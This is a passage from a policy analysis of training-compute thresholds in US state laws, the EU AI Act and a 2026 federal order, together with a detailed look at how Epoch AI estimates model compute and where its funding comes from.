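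| Takes effect | Never: vetoed | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 for registration; 1 January 2028 for the risk framework and audits |

The Illinois entry on updates is based on the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the text Pritzker signed. In New York, the office can write rules to implement the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and consider asking developers for more information, but the Act does not expressly allow it to change the compute or revenue figures.

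The shared definition leaves some doubt about companies that modify other developers' models. Suppose a startup takes an open model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it with another 10^24. The result counts as a frontier model because the total includes the original training run. But the startup probably doesn't count as a frontier developer, since the definition refers to computing power that the person "has used, or intends to use". SB 1047 dealt with this case more clearly by giving fine-tuning its own threshold, as the European Commission did later with its one-third rule. The state definitions also don't mention synthetic training data, which the Commission counts.

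The updating rules could leave California's definitions out of date, as happened with the MTOPS controls, which outlasted their usefulness because they were in a statute. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definitions so that they keep applying to frontier models, but only the legislature can change them. The Assembly committee's September analysis cites a projection that some models would use about 100 times as much compute by 2026 as in 2023. Starting from GPT-4's estimated 2 × 10^25 operations, that would be about 2 × 10^27, or 20 times the 10^26 threshold. As more companies pass the threshold, sparing small ones will depend more on the revenue test.

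A separate liability bill in the Illinois General Assembly combines the same numbers differently, defining a frontier model as one trained either with more than 10^26 operations or at a cost of more than $100 million. The bill would protect developers of such models from some legal claims, so they would want to be above its threshold but below those in the other laws.

### Regulating developers or models

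Many of the heavier duties in the three laws concern how a company runs itself. A large frontier developer has to explain how it secures unreleased models, organises internal oversight and handles the risks of models that only its staff use. This is the main argument for regulating developers instead of individual models. A thief who breaks into a company's network may be able to reach all its models, however much compute each took to train. A company that has built a dangerous capability into a large model may also soon be able to reproduce it in a smaller one.

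The July 2025 version of SB 53 was closer to this approach than the final law. It would have made any company with a model above 10^26 operations a "large developer" and required the company's safety protocol to cover its other foundation models too, unless the company explained why they posed no material catastrophic risk. In September the legislature limited the duties to models above the threshold.

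Revenue has practical advantages as a test for developers. A company knows its previous year's revenue before it plans a training run, and nobody has to settle which computing operations count. The laws include affiliates' revenue, so a large company can't avoid the test by putting its AI work into a small subsidiary.

But revenue can't fully replace compute. Many banks and supermarket chains take in more than $500 million a year, so a law still needs a way to identify the few companies that build leading models. The Assembly committee looked at compute because the most advanced models at any time are generally those trained with the most compute. Developers can also estimate compute before training, which the EU's rules rely on too.

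A revenue test can also miss an important developer. A new company with billions of dollars from investors and nothing to sell could train a model far above 10^26 operations and have only the lighter duties. SB 1047 would have covered it fully, because its cost test measured what the developer spent on training. California's legislators wrote in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, might pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that the state might then need another law.

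The combination in the state laws is a reasonable compromise if the main aim is to learn what the largest companies are doing. It is less suited to preventing catastrophes, since a developer's low revenue doesn't make its model safer.

### The federal order of June 2026

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It gave several agencies 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to develop a classified benchmarking process for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order doesn't use training compute, model size, cost or revenue to decide which models it covers.

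The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive computer systems, makes the determination. The director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The wording isn't entirely clear on whether "determination" means setting the threshold or classifying each model, but presumably it means both.

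The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer that takes part can:

1. ask the government whether a model it is working on is a covered frontier model
2. give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners
3. work with the government to choose those partners, who would use their early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

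The order states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence or clearance for new models, so a high score on the benchmark places no binding duty on the developer. Companies may still feel pressure to take part in the voluntary scheme. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, an analysis by the law firm Skadden, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) expect that companies that stay out may find it harder to win government contracts or be chosen as trusted partners. They also report that some commentators see the order as a possible first step towards stricter regulation, while others think a voluntary scheme is too weak for the threat.

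A capability benchmark addresses part of Newsom's objection, because it would cover a small model that is very good at hacking and exclude a large one that is bad at it. But the order covers only cyber capabilities, so it would exclude a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but wasn't especially good at hacking. The state laws would apply to that model if its training compute was high enough. A developer also can't know the benchmark result when it plans the training run, because there is no model to test yet.

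### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can check a model against a published compute threshold if the developer discloses enough, as Meta did for Llama 3.1 405B. Otherwise, they have to rely on estimates, and the state laws don't help much. For example, the report that SB 53 requires for each new model has to include its release date, languages and intended uses, but doesn't have to include its training compute.

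New York and Illinois will offer a partial check, because both states must publish a list of registered large frontier developers. If researchers estimate that a company with billions in revenue has trained a model above 10^26 operations, and the company isn't on the list, they can ask why. The lists name companies, not models, so they won't confirm any particular estimate. California has no such register, but its Department of Technology must aim for definitions that people other than the developer can verify.

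Outsiders don't know the federal benchmark's tasks or passing score, so they could not tell if the NSA raised the threshold for a favoured company. The agencies may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which leaves the choice to the government. Independent testers can measure a model's hacking ability with their own tasks, but they cannot convert their results to the government's scale.

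The order gives no reason for the secrecy, but developers could train their models to do well or badly on published tasks, and the tasks might reveal weaknesses in real systems or what the NSA itself can do. The government may well learn more about the danger from a secret test of hacking than from a public count of operations, but other lawmakers can't reuse a secret test. California, New York and Illinois could all adopt 10^26 because the number was in a public document. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology must align its advice with any definition in federal law or regulation, as far as that suits the Act's purposes, but it couldn't copy a classified threshold.

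## How well training compute works as a legal trigger

Critics of the compute thresholds say that training compute is a poor measure of danger. Supporters mostly agree, but argue that a legal trigger only has to identify models that need closer examination, and that no other metric does this as well.

### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler compared training compute with other metrics that a law could use. Their comparison with capability tests shows why they prefer compute as a starting point:

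| | Training compute | Capability tests |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks risk | Crudely | Better, but still imperfectly |
| Easy to measure | Yes | No: results vary with the wording of the questions, and testers can't easily prove that a model lacks an ability |
| Hard to game | Relatively, because less compute usually means a weaker model | No: a developer can choose favourable tests or make the model underperform |
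| Known before training | Yes, as a good estimate | No |
| Outsiders can check it | Yes, in principle | Only with expertise and access to the model |

Compute is also expensive. Heim and Koessler put the computing cost of a training run at about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, so a high threshold spares universities and most small companies. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* lists nearly the same advantages, but Heim co-wrote both works, so the second isn't independent support.

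Heim and Koessler propose matching the strictness of a duty to the quality of the metric that triggers it. A crude metric should trigger light duties, such as notifying a regulator and testing the model, and any more burdensome measures should depend on the test results. A company might have to guard a large model against theft from the start, but it could relax its security if testing showed little risk.

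Other laws already use simple thresholds this way. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess their risks. The US Environmental Protection Agency starts an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and carries out a fuller study only if it does.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the EU and US rules rely on the compute figures developers report, with no independent technical check. Cloud companies could confirm these figures because they bill customers by the chip-hour, but a developer that owns its data centres has no such bills.

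### Missed models and false alarms

A threshold can fail by missing a dangerous model or by catching a harmless one. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that some errors are unavoidable, because most risks vary continuously and a threshold is a sharp boundary.

A false alarm and a missed dangerous model have different consequences. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that when a law only requires registration, a false alarm means some extra paperwork for a company, while the government learns much more about leading models. The paper doesn't extend this defence to laws that restrict how companies release models, which would need a careful weighing of benefits and drawbacks. When a threshold misses a dangerous model, perhaps nobody outside the company will examine it before release. The state laws mostly require companies to write and publish documents,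 so false alarms are less of a problem under them than under the EU's AI Act, which also requires developers to reduce risks.

False alarms take up officials' time. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, counted around 20 models that appeared to be above 10^25 operations at the end of 2024. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gave a median forecast of 165 by the end of 2028, with 81 of them above 10^26. These forecasts don't show how many of the models will be harmless, but an agency that can examine 20 models properly may well be unable to examine 165.

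### More efficient algorithms

Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with fewer operations. If the compute needed for a fixed capability shrinks by a factor of r each year, the time it takes to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 operations is log 10 ÷ log r years:

| Yearly reduction | Time to fall tenfold |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.3 years |
| 3 times | 2.1 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years |

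If the training compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25, the European threshold, in about two years. The American states' threshold is 10^26, so the compute needed would fall below it almost at once.

The rate is uncertain. In 2024, Heim and Koessler found only a few papers on it and no agreement on which measure of performance to hold fixed. A rate based on how well models predict text may not apply to writing software or planning an experiment.

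The cost of reaching a given capability falls faster than the compute it requires, because chips also improve. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the number of operations a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. If the compute needed also falls threefold each year, matching the capability of a $70 million training run would cost about $3.5 million 2.1 years later, because it would take a tenth of the operations at half the price per operation.

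*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) gives examples of small models that overtook much larger ones. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed BLOOM, which has 176 billion. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best daily scores for models of up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of 39% to 77% in two years. Hooker led the research lab of the AI developer Cohere at the time, and the company turned her essay into advice for policymakers in *The Limits of Thresholds*.

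Her comparisons show rapid progress, but they are less direct evidence about compute thresholds than they seem, because they use the number of parameters. A small model trained on a lot of text can take more operations to train than a larger one trained on less. The leaderboard scores are also weak evidence of dangerous abilities.

Defenders of compute thresholds reply that the companies with the most compute can use the new algorithms too. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an October 2024 article in the AI newsletter Transformer, noted that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. If new dangers appear first in such models, a threshold lets regulators examine them early, even if smaller models catch up later.

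The later models may also do less harm. Heim and Koessler suggest that a threshold should fall no faster than algorithms improve, because society may adapt in the meantime. For example, software companies could spend two years using a large model to find and fix security flaws before small developers can build an equally good one. This argument is weaker for biological weapons, where defenders may need much longer to prepare.

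More efficient algorithms mainly cause a threshold to miss dangerous models. But companies are also spending more on compute, so the same threshold catches more models every year, some of which are probably harmless by then. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) warned California's expert group that a threshold could miss dangerous models and catch harmless ones at the same time.

### Reinforcement learning and distillation

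Heim and Koessler advised counting only pre-training compute, partly because the later stages of training used so little. In the cases they knew of, apart from one small robotics model, those stages used at most 14% as much compute as pre-training. Developers have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers.

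DeepSeek used this method to turn its V3 model into R1, a model that works through problems step by step. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) collects compute figures for V3 and several other models:

| Model | Training compute | Source of the figure | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | DeepSeek | Below both thresholds |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Epoch AI's estimate | Above the EU's only |
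| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Meta | Above the EU's only |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | Epoch AI's estimate | Above the EU's only |

DeepSeek trained V3 with about a sixth of GPT-4's estimated compute, yet claimed the model was comparable to the best closed models of late 2024. A developer can therefore come close to the leading models while staying well below the European threshold.

GPT-5 is a harder case for defenders of the 10^26 threshold. It was OpenAI's main model when it came out in August 2025, but Epoch concluded that it probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. OpenAI seems to have gained more from further training of a smaller model than from another increase in pre-training. If GPT-4.5 took more than 10^26 operations and Epoch is right about GPT-5, California's definition covers the older, generally weaker model and leaves out its successor.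 But GPT-5 would also be covered if Epoch's estimate were too low by a factor of only about 1.5.

This weakens the newsletter's claim that the leading models are always those with the most compute. A two- or threefold difference in compute between leading models is now weak evidence of which is more capable. This doesn't show that compute has stopped mattering, since GPT-5 still took about three times as much as GPT-4.

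Counting every stage of training, as California and the European Commission do, only partly solves the problem. An operation used for reinforcement learning may improve a model far more than one used for pre-training. Heim and Koessler cite research that puts the gain from improvements after pre-training at up to the equivalent of 5 to 20 times more training compute. They propose setting the threshold by what finished products can do, with a safety margin of perhaps a factor of ten for later improvements. In 2024 they expected such methods to improve all models together, so that a small model would not overtake those trained with many times its compute.

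Distillation is another way to stay below a threshold, since the Commission doesn't count the large model's training towards the small one's total. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn note in *Beyond FLOPs* that the RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in 2025, would have covered distilled versions of large models. The amended Act adopted California's rules, which don't address distillation. Like reinforcement learning, distillation mostly causes thresholds to miss models they are meant to cover.

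### Extra computation at run time

A user can also get better results from a finished model by spending more computation on each answer, for example by generating many answers and keeping the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual computation at run time can substitute for a roughly 100-fold increase in training compute. A model trained with 10^24 operations could then match one trained with 10^26.

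Someone with one important problem could use the extra computation, though a company with millions of users couldn't do so for every question. A model with 100 billion parameters performs about 2 × 10^11 operations for each token it writes, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 2 × 10^14. Generating 1,000 such answers takes about 2 × 10^17 operations, or about ten minutes on one Nvidia H100 at a third of its rated speed.

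The user must also be able to recognise the best answer, which is easier for a computer program that either runs or fails than for a laboratory procedure. This may be why Pistillo and Villalobos find that extra run-time computation replaces the most training compute in mathematics and coding. However, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that gains from a given method often level off, and that a GPT-4-level model might waste most of a 100,000-fold increase in run-time computation.

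*Beyond Training* (2026) finds that no existing threshold law attaches a duty to run-time computation. It still considers a training threshold useful for an early check, but not for addressing what happens after training. A developer can report training compute accurately and have the model classified correctly, yet the model can later become more dangerous without further training. This also counts as a missed model, even though the threshold may have worked as intended on the day of release.

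### Uses, domains and the choice of number

Hooker also argues that compute leaves out most of what makes a model dangerous. Two models can take the same number of operations to train even if only one of them had safety training. A modest model can also become more dangerous when a developer gives it a search engine, software tools or other models to work with.

In the March 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared trying to make a model that nobody can misuse to trying to make a computer that nobody can use for bad things. On this view, a law should be based on who uses a model, for what purpose and with what protections, none of which can be determined from its training compute.

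*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply from May 2024, accepts many of their points but argues that some protections belong at the model level. For instance, developers can test for dangerous knowledge before release, and to do so they have to test the model itself. Heim and Koessler also agree that most AI rules shouldn't depend on compute. They would address hiring discrimination through rules on hiring systems, and copyright through rules for all general-purpose models.

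I think this reply succeeds against the claim that model-level rules are pointless, but it leaves Hooker's examples standing.

Training compute does not measure how well a model is protected, so a compute threshold will cover some large models that are safe and miss some small ones that are dangerous.

Both errors occur in biology. According to Hooker, a protein model called xTrimoPGLM exceeded the separate threshold for biological models in Biden's order by a factor of about six but did not appear much riskier than earlier models. Galactica, a general science model with some ability to work with biological sequences, probably fell outside the category because most of its training data was not biological. A developer could deliberately avoid the biological threshold by keeping biological data below half of the total. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether compute thresholds make sense in biology,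 since there is little research on scaling there and specialised tools need about 100 times less compute than general models.

Hooker, Narayanan and Kapoor all object that lawmakers had no good basis for the compute thresholds they chose. The US Treasury added more thresholds in January 2025, in a rule on American investment in Chinese AI companies. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn report that the rule prohibits certain deals involving models trained with more than 10^25 operations and requires notice of others above 10^23.

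Heim and Koessler partly answer this by treating a threshold as a position relative to the leading models. In 2024, a threshold of 10^26 would have covered only models larger than any known one, whose abilities were hardest to predict. A threshold of 10^25 would also have covered the leading models of the day, and 10^24 would have added a wide safety margin but caused more false alarms. A regulator could choose among the three on this basis, but the choice would go out of date as the leading models advanced.

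### Legal loopholes

Pistillo and Villalobos support thresholds but worry that developers could exploit the definitions. They examine four techniques and propose a correction for each:

| Technique | What the developer does | Proposed correction |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains an existing model further | Count it once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute |
| Model reuse | Uses an existing model to speed up the training of a new one | Assume a saving of up to about 10 times |
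| Model expansion | Enlarges a trained model and continues training | Assume a saving of 20% to 76% |
| Run-time computation | Trains less and spends more on each answer | Count it, using estimates of how much training it replaces |

They wrote mainly about Biden's order and the text of the EU Act. The Commission's guidelines and the state laws have since partly closed the first gap by counting the compute used for fine-tuning.

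The other corrections would make the count less certain. Suppose a developer expands a model and reports a total of 6 × 10^24 operations. Training it from scratch would have taken 7.5 × 10^24 operations if expansion saved 20%, which is below the European threshold, or 2.5 × 10^25 if it saved 76%, which is well above it. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that their estimates come from experiments that weren't designed to measure these savings, so a company could reasonably challenge a legal duty that depended on these estimates.

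A threshold could also miss models if developers keep several below it and combine their answers, or stop training early. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn fear that stopping early would leave models more biased and prone to error. They give no example of a company doing this, and a deliberately weaker model would put a developer at a serious disadvantage in competing for customers. Heim and Koessler rely on this disadvantage when they call compute hard to circumvent. Their argument is strongest for the leading companies and weaker for a developer that could reach the same quality by distillation.

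### Updating the number

Regular updates are the simplest fix. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites a survey in which every US agency said that periodic reviews had improved its rules at least some of the time. Agencies were more likely to carry out reviews when these were scheduled at fixed intervals. Heim and Koessler want a check at least every couple of months, far more often than the yearly reviews in the state laws. Regulators with the power to update a threshold may still fail to act, as the delay in the EU shows.

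Any change to the number also reduces one kind of error at the price of more of the other.

Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with a relative one that covers the top 5% to 10% of models each year, ranked on an index of several measures. The EU defines the risk of poverty in a similar way, as an income below 60% of the median. The number of models to examine would be predictable, and officials wouldn't have to keep revising the threshold. But a company couldn't be sure before training whether its model would be covered. A dangerous model could also drop out of the top group just because others had overtaken it.

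### Effective compute

Effective compute is the number of training operations adjusted for better algorithms, much as economists adjust prices for inflation. A law could set its threshold at 10^26 operations of "2023-level" compute, meaning the capability that 10^26 operations would have produced with 2023 methods.

The result depends heavily on the assumed rate of progress. For a model trained in 2026 with 4 × 10^24 operations, three years of progress give:

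| Yearly efficiency gain | 2023-level effective compute |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.2 × 10^25 |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| 6 times | 8.6 × 10^26 |

The model would be below the threshold at the lowest rate and far above it at the highest. A regulator could instead measure the model's performance directly, but would have to choose a test and wait until after training. Heim and Koessler therefore advise against using effective compute in regulation for now, though they think it suits companies' internal safety policies.

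A May 2024 draft of California's SB 1047 also covered models that developers could reasonably expect to match the performance, on common benchmarks, of a 2024 model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The final bill dropped this test. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) treats the change as an example of politics weakening a regulation. The test would still have covered equally capable models as better algorithms reduced the compute needed to train them, but developers and officials would have had to agree on a forecast of a model's benchmark scores before the model existed.

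### Counting run-time computation

Pistillo and Villalobos recommend counting run-time computation towards the thresholds. This is difficult because the total then depends on how people use a model, and one model can have millions of users who use very different amounts of computation. If the developer has published the weights, it can't see how much they use. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests a possible compromise in which a law keeps the test of 10^26 operations of pre-training and adds a second test with a lower threshold.

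Testing a model would probably be an easier way to account for run-time computation. Heim and Koessler say evaluators should apply fine-tuning and other improvements to bring out as much of a model's ability as possible. Testers could also let the model generate thousands of answers to a problem, as a determined attacker might. This would reveal more about the danger than adding up everyone's use, but only for models that somebody has decided to test.

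### Capability tests after the filter

Most defenders of thresholds want models that cross the compute threshold to then be tested for their capabilities. This would correct false alarms, because a developer whose large model turns out to be harmless can ask for lighter duties. Dangerous models below the threshold would still be missed, because they would never be tested.

A law therefore needs a second way to cover small models. Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with the number of users. In the EU, the Commission can designate models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk. The state laws have no equivalent. The federal government's classified benchmark could cover some small models, but only if their developers volunteer.

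Regulators could also test a random sample of models just below a threshold, alongside those just above it. If the two groups did equally well on dangerous tasks, the threshold would be in the wrong place or compute would be the wrong metric. This test would give more direct evidence than the comparisons with DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5, which rely on general ability and, for GPT-5, on an outside estimate of its compute.

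## Epoch AI's datasets as shared evidence

The training compute estimates for GPT-4 and GPT-5 used in the debate over thresholds come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit with about 20 staff. No law refers to its figures. But many large developers keep their training compute secret, and in those cases academics, journalists and the European Commission's advisers tend to rely on Epoch's estimates.

### From a 2022 paper to a public database

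Epoch started in 2021 as a group of volunteers who collected data on machine-learning models, according to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*. Their data went into the 2022 paper by Sevilla and colleagues, who called compute a "quantifiable proxy" for progress in the field. The volunteers founded Epoch as an organisation in April 2022, two months after the paper. It soon had 13 staff and a $1.96 million grant from Open Philanthropy, and another nonprofit, Rethink Priorities, handled its administration. Epoch became independent in early 2025. Its director is Jaime Sevilla, the paper's lead author.

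The database has grown from the paper's 123 systems to over 3,700, going back to 1950. Epoch AI calls a model notable if it advanced the state of the art, has over 1,000 citations or a million monthly users, cost over $1 million to develop, or mattered historically. It calls a model "frontier" if it was among the top ten by training compute when it came out.

Epoch AI also lists the specifications of over 170 AI chips and tracks more than 500 computing clusters. It uses satellite images and building permits to follow the construction of large data centres. The largest that it knows of, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips and cost about $35 billion.

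### How Epoch estimates undisclosed compute

If a developer publishes its training compute, Epoch records that figure. Otherwise, Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes three methods. Epoch prefers to count operations, with the 6ND formula for language models. If it lacks the details for that, it uses the hardware method, which needs a figure for utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips actually reach. For example, OpenAI wrote that it had trained an image model, ImageGPT, for roughly 2,500 days of work by a single V100 chip. Epoch assumed 16-bit arithmetic and 30% utilisation:

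2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × (1.25 × 10^14) FLOP/s × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

Epoch had to estimate GPT-4's training compute from second-hand reports of the hardware and training time. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), cites a report of about 25,000 A100 chips. At a third of their rated speed, these would take 93 days to reach Epoch's estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 operations. The study gives typical ranges of 20% to 60% of rated speed and two to four months of training. Over those ranges, the same chips could have performed between 8 × 10^24 and 4.9 × 10^25 operations. GPT-4 was therefore probably above the European threshold, and it was well below the American one.

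The third method infers compute from test scores. Epoch takes models with known compute, fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute for each benchmark, and reads off the compute that would match the undisclosed model's score. Its estimate is the median over all the benchmarks. Epoch AI tested the method by hiding the true figure for models whose compute it knew:

| Model | Known compute | Estimate from benchmarks |
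|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 |

On average the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2. The error for Qwen2.5 72B was large enough to move the model from below the European threshold to above it.

Lawmakers chose training compute because it is supposed to indicate capability, but benchmark estimates infer compute from capability. These estimates therefore can't be evidence that compute predicts capability, and Epoch tells users to exclude them from any study of that question. The method also fails for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which get part of their score from extra computation at run time.

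Epoch attaches a grade to each record. Each grade corresponds to a 90% confidence interval:

| Grade | Error in either direction | Interval for an estimate of 2 × 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times | 6.7 × 10^24 to 6 × 10^25 |
| Likely | 10 times | 2 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^26 |
| Speculative | 31 times | 6.5 × 10^23 to 6.2 × 10^26 |

Even a Confident estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP doesn't establish that a model's training compute is above 10^25 FLOP. Epoch's documentation gives GPT-4 as an example of a Speculative record. But the grade describes the least certain of a model's compute, parameter count and dataset size, so the compute figure may be more certain than the grade suggests.

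Epoch's compute figure also doesn't quite match the legal definition, because Epoch records fine-tuning compute in a separate column, while California and the European Commission add it to the total. The difference could be considerable for a model trained with a lot of reinforcement learning.

### Checking Llama 3.1 405B against Meta's own figures

Meta disclosed enough about Llama 3.1 405B to try both main methods. The 6ND formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta also reported about 30.8 million hours of H100 use, at 38% to 43% of a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second:

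(30.8 × 10^6) hours × 3,600 seconds × (9.89 × 10^14) FLOP/s × 0.38 ≈ 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP

With 43% utilisation, the result is 4.7 × 10^25. The hardware method gives a figure 10% to 24% above the formula's. Part of the difference comes from attention, which the formula leaves out. Erben and colleagues note that about 5% of the training used very long texts, for which attention takes a lot of compute, and a detailed count that includes attention gives 4.06 × 10^25. The rest may come from chip-hours that Meta used on restarts and failed steps, since utilisation figures usually describe normal running.

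Llama 3.1 405B is so far above the European threshold that the gap between the two methods doesn't affect its status. But suppose the formula gave 8.5 × 10^24 for another model. With the same gap, the hardware method would give between 9.3 × 10^24 and 1.06 × 10^25, so the model could fall on either side of the threshold. The Commission accepts both methods and an error of 30%, so a provider could honestly choose the method with the lower result. Erben and colleagues would require providers to report both results.

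They recommend the hardware method as the main method for regulators, although Epoch prefers to count operations. The difference makes sense because the hardware method depends on utilisation, which a developer has measured but an outsider has to guess. A developer can also report its chip-hours without revealing the model's design.

### How many models are above the thresholds

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models that it estimated were trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. It had checked the recent releases of seven companies with enough hardware, then searched leaderboards and popular open models for others. Epoch rated nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative. It gave no figure for eight of the speculative ones. It included OpenAI's video generator Sora, for instance, because Sora's output was better than that of a Meta model trained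 with just under 10^25 FLOP, and because OpenAI had more computing power. Epoch could not confidently rule out that another 22 models had also reached the threshold.

Only two models on the list, xAI's Grok 3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (a speculative 1.5 × 10^26), had estimates above 10^26. The estimate for GPT-4.5 was 6.4 × 10^25, slightly below Epoch's later estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5. Yet Epoch AI also argued that GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5. These three claims can't all be right, so Epoch presumably raised its figure for GPT-4.5. If the original figure was correct, neither model was above the American threshold.

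Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), published on 30 May 2025, forecast the number of notable models above 10^26:

| Scenario | By the start of 2027 | By the start of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | about 80 | 528 |

For the forecast, Epoch first calculates the compute of each year's largest training run from expected spending, chip prices and training time. It then assumes that other models' training compute will be distributed below that maximum roughly as it was from 2010 to 2024. In the median scenario, the compute of the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year and the hardware for it costs $200 billion by 2030. Epoch lowered its spending assumptions after finding that the training runs in the first version of the forecast would have needed an unreasonable amount of electricity.

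*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, published in April 2025, forecast 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028 (90% intervals). This forecast is compatible with Epoch's median scenario, which would reach about 120 models above 10^26 FLOP by then if the count grew steadily between the scenario's two dates.

### Who has used the figures

The most direct policy use of Epoch's data is in a study that Erben and colleagues wrote for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service. It is one of six studies that the European Commission (2025) presented as groundwork for applying the AI Act. Erben and colleagues used Epoch's database to check whether the hardware and formula methods agree when developers disclose the details for both. They found that the results were similar, and cited earlier work in which the two methods differed by at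 most a factor of two even when some details had to be guessed.

The study recommends raising the European threshold from 10^25 to 10^26. Erben and colleagues argue that a threshold is most useful for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and that 10^25 catches too many, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. Epoch's count of 33 models above 10^25 supports the claim that it catches too many. But 10^26 would have been too high in mid-2025, when it would have covered only two of those models, and by Epoch's median forecast it would be too low by the start of 2027, when it would cover about 30. Erben and colleagues expected the threshold to need adjusting and proposed reviewing it twice a year.

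The study's four authors include Sevilla and Lennart Heim, who worked on the 2022 paper. The same people therefore helped build the dataset, used it to test the measurement methods and advised the EU on where to put the threshold. They are well qualified to do so, but their study can't count as an independent check on Epoch's data. The study also fits awkwardly with Epoch AI's statement that it makes no policy recommendations, although it does say that it does not represent the views of the authors' employers or the Commission.

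In its published answers to questions about general-purpose models, the European Commission says that a training run at the threshold costs tens of millions of euros, citing Epoch's 2024 work. It uses the figure to explain why the threshold affects only a handful of companies. The figure is higher than the $7 million that Heim and Koessler gave for computing alone, so it may include other costs.

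In legal and policy research, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* and LexisNexis both rely on Epoch's estimates for particular models. Neither can be used to check the other's figures for those models, because a mistake in Epoch's database would appear in both.

There is less evidence that other governments use Epoch's work, and most of it comes from Epoch itself. Epoch AI says the UK government cites its research, but doesn't name a document. In its report on 2025, Epoch AI (2026) says it advised the UK's AI Security Institute and briefed members of the US Congress and their staff. It also lists a Federal Reserve note on AI competition and the International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* among the publications that mention its work. No Congressional Research Service report that relies on Epoch's data has turned up. In all of these cases Epoch's work serves as evidence,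 and no company has gained or lost a legal duty because of an Epoch estimate.

### Funding and the FrontierMath dispute

Epoch AI depends heavily on one donor, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which has given it about $47.8 million since 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. This is roughly 95% of the donations for which Epoch publishes an amount. The foundation also funded RAND's research on AI risk and most of the Georgetown centre that Ben Buchanan came from. A critic such as Senator Cruz could object that one foundation funds much of the research on compute policy, though nothing shows that it has influenced Epoch's numbers.

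Epoch also does paid work for companies whose models it tracks, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. Its work for OpenAI led to a public dispute. In November 2024 Epoch released FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, without saying that OpenAI had funded it. The funding became public that December, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had achieved a record score on the benchmark. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, and some of the mathematicians who wrote them said they hadn't known about the company's role. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, admitted that Epoch should have been more open. He said that the contract had prevented earlier disclosure and that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems.

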